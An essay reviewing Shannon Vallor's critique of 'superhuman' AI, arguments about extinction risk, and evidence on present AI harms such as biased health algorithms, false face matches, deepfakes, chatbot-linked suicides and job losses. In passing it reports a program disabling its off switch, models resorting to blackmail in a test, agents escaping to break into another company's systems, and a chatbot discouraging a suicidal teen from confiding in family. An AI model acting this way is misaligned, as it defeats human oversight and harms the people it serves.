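In September 2023 Vallor and Yoshua Bengio both spoke at a machine-learning conference. This account of their exchange comes only from Vallor's essay in Noema magazine, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. Her talk criticised the word "superhuman", and his, which came next, used it often. Afterwards she asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. Before she could finish, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and then why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. Later in the session he returned to her question and seemed to want some common ground.

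Vallor writes that she was shocked when he wouldn't, at first, grant that human intelligence includes much more than the abilities of current AI tools. His view of the brain didn't shock her, because she thinks computational theories of the mind are respectable, even if wrong or incomplete.

Vallor agrees with Bengio more than this exchange suggests. She shares his worry about putting powerful and unpredictable systems into defence and critical infrastructure, and she agrees that governments urgently need to control them better. She objects to the word "superhuman" because she thinks these points can be made without it.

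Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that "superhuman" means "human, but more so". A cheetah outruns every person, but no one calls it superhuman. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, and can also fly. So a machine that beats people at tasks would be superhuman only if performing tasks were all there was to being human. She points out that playing with a child is intelligent behaviour, but a parent who treats it as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong.

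She makes the same complaint about the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That definition leaves out whatever has no market price. She fears that people who adopt such definitions will start to see themselves as slow and unreliable machines.

Vallor's point about the word "superhuman" is weak. People often use it of a single ability, as in superhuman strength, and a chess program can play at a superhuman level without anyone thinking less of humanity. Her concern about definitions is stronger. Suppose a hospital defines a nurse's job as giving the right doses, keeping records and answering questions. A machine might outperform every nurse at those tasks, and the hospital could dismiss them without noticing that nobody was left to sit with a frightened patient. Psychologists would need to establish whether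 talk of superhuman AI changes how people see themselves. Vallor's evidence is that after her talks someone in the audience will tell her that people, too, are only predicting the next word.

#### Does this answer the argument about extinction?

The argument for extinction risk mostly doesn't depend on the word "superhuman". Carlsmith's premises require systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at work that brings power, but they don't require systems to feel anything. Bengio similarly wrote in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that existential risk depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, whether or not it is conscious.

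Vallor conceded to Gordon that it isn't irrational to worry, and that more powerful machines could do a lot of damage "even if they remain mindless". But in September 2025 she said in Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church's *The Future's Not Written* that AI isn't going to take over the world or exterminate us. That is a much stronger claim, and she needs more than the absence of consciousness to support it.

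Some of her other arguments do bear on extinction. In the interview with Gordon, she said that nobody was close to building AGI and that many of the feared scenarios were unlikely to arise for 50 or 100 years, if ever, though she allowed that a sudden jump in computing might change this. If she is right about timing, Carlsmith's first premise fails for now. But she gave that estimate in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

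She also said that AI tools have no desires and therefore "no need to come after us for anything". Omohundro and Bostrom tried to answer this argument. Disabling its off switch can raise the expected score of a program built to maximise that score, even if the program doesn't want anything in the way people do. The mirror metaphor doesn't rule out such behaviour either. Human writing is full of people who lie, threaten and blackmail to save themselves, and a system that reproduces patterns in that writing may reproduce this behaviour too, as the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment may have done.

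Finally, Vallor suspects the motives of those who warn of extinction. She told Gordon that these warnings come mainly from celebrities and people with a stake in the industry, and that most other machine-learning researchers know better. But about half of the researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Even allowing for the low response rate, the worry clearly extends beyond celebrities. Hudson also thinks that Vallor's portrayal of the technology elite as villains hides more complicated issues.

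### Why does she call the surrender of judgement existential?

Vallor told Gordon that AI contributes to two existential risks that are closer than a takeover. One is climate change, since large models use a lot of energy and could make it harder to cut emissions. The other is a risk to human freedom and purpose, which is existential in the sense used by twentieth-century existentialists. She takes the idea of *autofabrication*, or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Unlike animals, people have to decide what kind of person to become and what kind of society to live in. She fears that they will let machines make these decisions for them.

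Vallor's smallest example is an email program that drafts replies. When she answers a friend herself, she has to ask whether her reply is honest and kind, but she skips that question if she glances at a draft and presses "send". This doesn't matter for a marketing email. But she thinks that over years of messages to friends and colleagues, people could lose the habit of deciding how to treat each other.

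A larger example is "Franchise", a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov that she mentioned to New Humanist. In the story, a computer called Multivac questions a single voter and works out from his answers who would have won the election, so nobody else needs to vote. Even if the computer always predicted the result correctly, citizens would no longer argue and change their minds before an election. They would also find it hard to hold anyone responsible, because a minister could blame a cruel decision on the program. In a passage from *The AI Mirror* that Hudson quotes, Vallor warns that opaque systems offer powerful people an "accountability shield".

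Vallor argues that people, not machines, are taking this power. She says companies and governments benefit when people believe AI is more objective than they are, because those who distrust their own judgement are less likely to demand a say.

Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers Vallor's argument about time the most original part of the book. She warns that people will mistake prediction, which extends the past, for moral imagination, which lets them pursue something that has never existed. In a relevant 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them take ideas from an AI. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories were also more like one another, so the group as a whole explored less.

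An experiment on honesty fits her worry about delegation even better. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die roll they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported it themselves. Others let a machine report for them and told it how far to favour profit over accuracy, so they could cheat without stating a lie. Only 12 to 16 per cent of them stayed honest. The experiment shows that delegation can make people less honest at the time, but not that it damages their character later.

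#### When does delegation become surrender?

Vallor accepts that people can rely on doctors, accountants and route planners without giving up their freedom. She told New Humanist that handing over mundane decisions is fine, but that decisions about who gets hired, healed, jailed or killed in war are different. Her idea of the space of reasons suggests a possible way to distinguish them. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can ask for the reasons, get a second opinion and refuse the treatment, whereas a defendant whose judge simply adopts the sentence a program recommends may get no reasons that anyone is willing to defend.

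The surrender may not be an existential risk in the usual sense, which requires a permanent loss. Vallor expects resistance. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who argued that the microwave oven helped revive cooking because people noticed what they were missing. If people can recover their judgement in the same way, the loss will be serious but temporary. It could become permanent if whoever controlled the machines also controlled what people knew and believed, and could therefore prevent a revival. Vallor fears something like this, but she doesn't estimate how likely it is.

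Vallor has also expressed concern about more immediate psychological harm. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *The AI Mirror: Through the Looking Glass*, she refers to damage from chatbots ranging from "cognitive deskilling" to delusions and suicides. She argues that the technical fixes AI companies have proposed are not enough.

### Can people lose moral skill?

Vallor set out her argument about moral skill at length in her first book, *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). It belongs to virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. On The Good Robot, a podcast on technology and feminism, she explained that nobody is born with courage, honesty or compassion. People copy these virtues from others, practise them, and learn to adapt them to new situations. A soldier in battle and a doctor performing a painful procedure on a child both need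 courage, but they must show it in very different ways.

Vallor argues that virtues come from repeated practice and that technology changes what people practise. It can therefore give people more practice in a virtue or take that practice away, and without practice the virtue may weaken or never develop. For example, a son who cares for his ageing mother learns patience partly by failing at it. He may have more energy to be patient with her if a robot does all the lifting, but he may never learn patience if it does all the caring. Vallor considered both possibilities in her 2015 paper *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, so she doesn't claim that technology always does harm.

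#### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill by relying on AI comes from four clinics in Poland. At the end of 2021, they introduced a system that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

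| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, doctors' adenoma detection rate when working without it was 6 percentage points lower than before. If the drop was real, in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they would have missed adenomas that they would previously have found. The estimate of the drop has a wide range of statistical uncertainty, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

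There are other explanations. The researchers didn't assign patients to AI at random, so those examined without it may have differed from the earlier patients. The study also included 1,382 examinations in the second period against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. It had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may have kept it but paid less attention once they were used to the system pointing things out.

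#### Workers, pupils and programmers

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, who gave 936 examples of how they had used it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), they report that people who trusted the AI more said they thought less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own abilities said they thought more critically. The study relied on people's own accounts of their effort and didn't test how well they could think. It also doesn't show whether trust in AI makes people less critical or whether less critical people trust AI more.

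Experiments with learners are more convincing, because researchers can decide who gets the AI. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 during mathematics practice did 48 per cent better than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later test that no one could use AI for. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers did 127 per cent better in practice, and about as well in the test as pupils who had practised without AI.

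Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 developers to complete a task with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz on the tools afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who couldn't. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who let it write the code.

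Both experiments support what Vallor says about thinking in her lecture. She compares a chatbot to a catapult that throws a robot to the top of a mountain. The robot gets there, but anyone riding on its back learns nothing about climbing. The experiments also support her view that design matters, since the chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the damage.

None of these studies measured moral skill, so they don't show that people lose it. Finding an adenoma is a visual skill, and the pupils were learning mathematics. Vallor's argument requires that kindness and honesty depend on practice in much the same way. That is plausible, and Aristotle thought so too, but people may get more practice at moral skills elsewhere. A pupil who uses a chatbot for all his homework may do no other mathematics, while someone who lets a program write her emails still has to deal with her family, neighbours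 and colleagues in person. To test the moral claim directly, researchers could follow new nurses for a year, give some of them AI help with difficult messages to families, and then have independent judges compare how both groups handle such conversations alone.

### What does she want instead?

Vallor says she is not against technology or AI. In Noema, she welcomes AI for cleaning up the environment, exploring space, maintaining infrastructure, cutting tax forms and other paperwork, and analysing complex systems such as the climate. She has also suggested using AI to find patterns of political corruption and to identify victims of human trafficking. In her lecture, she defends the cost of AlphaFold, arguing that it solved a problem that might otherwise have taken decades or centuries and that the solution will save lives.

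She thinks anyone should have a good reason before using AI. In the interview with Gordon, she advised charities and public bodies to ask what problem they are trying to solve, whether AI is the best way to solve it, and whether a smaller system or no AI at all would do. They should also ask who would suffer if the system went wrong, and involve those people before anyone builds it. For example, a charity's chatbot for helping disabled people find public services could invent a rule and cause someone to miss a payment, so the people who would depend on it should help decide whether the risk is acceptable and how to reduce it. A named person should be responsible at every stage, including the data, the testing, the decision to release the system, and the repair of any harm it does.

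Vallor wants governments to stop rewarding growth regardless of what it produces, and suggests that tax relief for companies and wealthy investors could depend on what they do for health, sustainability and social trust. She favours shared public control over data that taxpayers have funded, so that companies can't take it and sell it back. A review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that she also rejects the idea that regulation prevents innovation. Companies kept improving cars after governments introduced driving licences, traffic laws and safety standards.

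The same review finds few concrete recommendations in *The AI Mirror*, and reports that Vallor apologises in the book for not explaining how to govern AI. Lee also thinks her proposals lack institutional detail. The criticism is fair for her economic ideas. For instance, if tax relief depended on a company's emissions, the company could close its dirtiest factory and buy the same goods from a supplier abroad, which would improve its score without making the air cleaner. Vallor doesn't say who would design measures that are hard to cheat, or how. Her advice to charities is much more practical, and a public agency could adopt it immediately.

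In *Lost in the mirror*, a review for Physics World, Malone disputes one use of AI that Vallor welcomes. Vallor writes in the book that it would be more prudent to spend scarce public money on research than on training many more science communicators, and that AI could help fill the gap. Malone replies that explaining science requires human connection, and that a system without understanding could deepen public distrust. This closely resembles Vallor's own case against AI in teaching. A parent afraid of a vaccine may need someone to listen to her before any summary of the evidence will help.

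Vallor's questions help only organisations willing to ask them. A newspaper that keeps its reporters for good reasons may still lose readers to a rival that uses AI to publish ten times as many articles. Vallor believes that governments know how to regulate dangerous technologies but have lost the political will to do it. If so, her proposals depend on voters who still trust their own judgement enough to demand regulation.

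## What harm are existing AI systems doing, and how well is it documented?

The harms that worry Vallor build up slowly and are hard to measure. Other critics of the AI industry focus on people it has already hurt, such as a man police arrested because of a faulty face match. The best known of these critics are Timnit Gebru; Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at Gebru's institute; and Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased software. They want researchers and regulators to deal with such harms first. The evidence is strong for some of these harms and thin for others.

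### From "Stochastic Parrots" to "The AI Con"

Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced in December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over a research paper, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021). Google said she had resigned. In the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and their co-authors asked whether language models had become too big.

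"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that even a huge collection of web pages leaves most people out. OpenAI trained its model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. The developers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, and so probably lost writing by gay and transgender people along with the pornography. The paper recommends that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

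Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their account, it joins words based on how they tend to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may trust text that nobody is accountable for. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

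The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that most of these dangers have little to do with a model's size, since a small model can also pick up prejudices from its training text. He is right about prejudice, but size does affect how much energy training takes and whether anyone can check the data.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. They argue that selling these under one name makes software that decides who gets welfare benefits seem more credible because chatbots are fluent. Bender developed the point in her January 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence*. Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix apply it to the industry's opponents in *What Do We Mean When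 We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), arguing that protesting against "AI" as a single thing reinforces the companies' hype.

Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on the AI industry's harms and hype. That October she told Democracy Now! that the industry's leaders promote their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and that they lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws.

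The five kinds of automation cause different harms, so the evidence for one says little about another.

### Discrimination in health care

The strongest study of a system in use is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra nurses and appointments. It used each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year, on the assumption that the patients who cost the most are the sickest.

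The assumption that patients who cost more need more help failed for Black patients, who cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. Suppose two women both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees her specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't take time off work, misses appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first woman higher, although the second may need help more.

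Obermeyer's team had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that selecting equally sick Black and White patients at the same rate would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

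The algorithm was clearly a cause, because the researchers could trace the disparity to the quantity it predicted. How many people it harmed is less clear. Industry estimates of about 200 million Americans a year cover everyone such tools assess, most of whom would never have qualified for extra help, though people sometimes cite the figure as a count of victims. The researchers measured who was selected for that help, but not who became sicker or died.

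The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. No public register lists the hospitals that still use cost as a stand-in for illness.

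Language models can discriminate in medicine too. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They wrote 32 versions of each case, changing only the description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients six to seven times as often as was medically justified.

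The descriptions must have caused these differences. No patient received this advice, though, so the study shows what could happen if hospitals relied on these models, but not how often it happens.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. Each program was wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women in this test and in a second one, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran after the companies had updated their software.

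| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

The improvement shows that a public audit can pressure companies. Later writers often overstate the original finding. She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored*, for example, describes it as an error rate in "facial recognition", but these programs didn't identify anyone. Better evidence about identification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested 189 algorithms in 2019. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Black or Asian as when they were White. The differences were much smaller for the most accurate algorithms.

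Bender and Hanna describe two arrests that followed false facial recognition matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because software had matched his driving licence photograph to footage of a thief. Three years later they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours over a car theft, although the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Both are Black, as are most people known to have been falsely matched.

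The software was only part of the cause. In both cases, police put the matched person's photo in a line-up, and a witness picked it out. The software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so when it selects the wrong person, a witness may well make the same mistake. In 2024, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches by facial recognition software. The true number is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. Each case is well documented, so together they are strong evidence that the harm occurs, but we can't reliably estimate its scale from them.

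Researchers at the main conferences pay little attention to race. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only 254 that focused on race. The classification covered only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some relevant papers.

### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that makes a real person appear to do something they didn't. Bender and Hanna write that apps which "undress" people in photographs let pupils harass classmates with a few clicks. They say 99 per cent of deepfakes are of women. That figure matches a 2023 count by the company Security Hero, but the count covered only people shown in pornographic deepfakes, and many fraudulent deepfakes imitate men.

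There are several counts of how common sexual deepfakes are, and they measure different things:

- The American charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and about one in 17 said that somebody had made a fake nude of them. In the whole American population of that age, this would be about 2 million people, but the estimate depends on the answers of roughly 70.
- UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. This is also an extrapolation from surveys.
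- The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts look at each file themselves, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. It counts only what its analysts find.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and the sample couldn't show who had consented.

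The surveys depend on what young people know and are willing to report. Some girls may never learn that a fake exists, and others may have heard only a rumour. Still, all these counts seem unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction, and the increase in the Internet Watch Foundation's figure is too large to be explained by analysts looking harder.

AI's role as a cause is also fairly clear. Faking a nude photograph used to take skill and time, and generative AI now lets a teenager do it in a minute, though a person still decides to make each one. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images without consent, and since May 2026 it has required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Researchers have studied the number of images much more than the lasting effects on victims.

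### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative who used a chatbot died by suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

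The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. Seven more suits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

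Chat records make these cases unusually well documented. If the quotations in the complaints are accurate, the chatbot produced messages to a suicidal child that no counsellor would be allowed to send. But lawyers choose which quotations to include, and even a complete record couldn't show whether he would have lived without the chatbot. The chatbot could have contributed to his death without being the only cause.

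Almost nothing is known about how often chatbots contribute to suicide. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, but the figure shows only that people in distress use ChatGPT. About 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the world's average rate, there would be about 70,000 such deaths among them each year even if the product had no effect. A list of users who died therefore can't establish that chatbots raise the suicide rate, and a chatbot that raised it slightly could cause many deaths without a noticeable change in national statistics.

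Experiments have so far answered narrower questions. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally handled the most and least dangerous questions as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on those in between. In another study that year, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave adults with mental health problems a chatbot designed for therapy. Those with depression reported an average fall in symptoms of 51 per cent, a larger improvement than people on a waiting list reported. This suggests that chatbots can help or harm depending on their design, but clinical staff supervised this one, so the result doesn't show that a general chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager.

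### Young people's jobs

Bender and Hanna argue that AI hype threatens stable careers and replaces them with gig work. The best evidence for lost jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who use payroll records covering millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they put this group's employment 19 per cent below that of its peers.

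The 19 per cent is the gap in employment between the exposed group and its peers, so it does not show how many jobs were lost. If both groups started at 100 and the peers grew to 110, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed group at about 89, which is a fall. If the peers grew to 124, the exposed group would still be at about 100, and the young people in it would have missed out on growth without losing any jobs.

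Other researchers find no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 per cent. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment at their firms.

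These results can be reconciled. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 5 per cent of an occupation and their employment falls by 19 per cent, total employment falls by less than 1 per cent, a drop that could easily go unnoticed in an average for all workers. The Danish records also ended in 2024, and it is usually harder to dismiss staff in Denmark than in the United States.

It is harder to show that AI caused the Stanford gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped taking on juniors. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole company, and they find the gap outside the technology industry too. But the gap starts to open in late 2022, when few firms were making serious use of generative AI. Companies may also cut junior posts because they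 expect AI to do the work, whether or not it can.

Freelance work offers a cleaner test because clients can change their habits quickly. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on the site Upwork in the most affected occupations, such as writing, got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. The loss is modest, but its timing makes AI the likely cause. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that AI has harmed some beginners and freelancers, but not that it has caused mass unemployment.

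### Electricity, carbon and water

*Stochastic Parrots* discussed environmental harm before any other danger. Its most striking figure came from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that developing one language model through an automated search for the best design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 57 average people emit in a year. The estimate was far too high. Google had run the search, so it had the records, though it also had an interest in a low number. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, less than one person's annual emissions. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient hardware and a much larger search than Google had used.

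The same authors estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the paper was right about where the industry was heading even though its example was wrong. Bender and colleagues also warned that running models might eventually take far more energy than training them. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to bear the effects of climate change for the sake of English-language models.

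The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projects that use will reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The 2024 figure is sound, but it covers all data centres, including those that run email and video, and companies publish too little for outsiders to separate AI's share reliably.

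One person's use of a chatbot adds very little to electricity and water use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours and about five drops of water. Fifty such requests a day would use 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, while an average American home uses more than 10,000. Google's figures exclude training and video generation, and they count only the water used at the data centre, not the water used to produce its electricity.

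People who live near a data centre may still pay heavily. The independent monitor of the electricity market serving 13 American states and Washington, D.C., calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power for one year. Customers pay most of that through their bills, whether or not they use AI.

Claims about water have been less reliable. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. The writer Andy Masley noticed that a confusion over units had made the figure for the population's water use about 1,000 times too low, and Hao acknowledged the error. In the notes to the November 2026 podcast *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) credits Gebru with exposing the "devastating environmental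 toll" of data centres. "Devastating" is a better description of the effects on some towns with noisy gas turbines or dry wells than of AI's share of worldwide emissions, which is still small.

### Do the critics underestimate the technology?

*Stochastic Parrots* says that models perform no "actual language understanding". It cites experiments on BERT, a Google model from 2018. In one, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT had learned that certain words, such as "not", tended to appear in correct answers. When the researchers changed the test so that these clues no longer helped, it did no better than guessing.

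That was good evidence about BERT, but Bender has kept much the same view of far stronger systems. In These Times' *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* says *The AI Con* treats large language models as "souped-up autocomplete". That description gives no reason to expect a model to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture, as OpenAI's did in May 2026. The law-research site LLRX's *Book Review* concludes that *The AI Con* falls short as an objective analysis, though it accepts the book's concern about energy and the loss of mentoring at work.

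Gebru and Bender responded to the events of 2026 in an essay for MIT Technology Review, which also appeared in Turkish as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*. They report that mathematicians found some of OpenAI's results less original than they had seemed and accused the company of using other people's work without proper credit, though these criticisms don't show that the proofs are wrong. They also point out that answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, so companies don't have to pay data workers to label them.

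Gebru and Bender attribute the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's negligence, and say the phrase "models out of control" hides that negligence. Poor security may explain how the agents got out, but they needed skill to break into another company's computers. A company's negligence is more dangerous when the software it fails to contain is more capable.

Calling the technology useless would also weaken part of the critics' own case. KQED quotes Bender as saying that it "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". That fits the faulty face matches and the health-care algorithm, which hurt people by failing at their supposed purpose, but deepfake apps do harm by working as advertised. Bender and Hanna can account for job losses without conceding that the technology works, because they argue that employers replace good services with cheap imitations. An employer who does that may eventually lose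 customers and hire people back, but one whose software works as well as a junior programmer doesn't have that reason to rehire.

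## Does concern about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

Bender, Gebru and many others who document present harms think that talk of extinction makes those harms harder to fix. In June 2023 *Nature* took their side in an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* notes in reply that talk of extinction had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

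The distraction claim combines four claims that researchers can test separately:

- *Public concern*: people who hear warnings of extinction worry less about present harms.
- *Research*: work on catastrophic risk replaces work on discrimination, privacy and similar harms.
- *Funding*: donors and governments pay for work on extinction with money that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
- *Law and policy*: politicians do less about present harms because they are busy with future ones.

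All four compare the real world with one in which fewer people talked about extinction. Nobody can observe that other world, so the best evidence comes from experiments and from cases where both concerns compete for the same budget or agenda.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the distraction claim premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They concluded that it is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. The paper isn't a neutral assessment, because Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

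### Do warnings of extinction change what people worry about?

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

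The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
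| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

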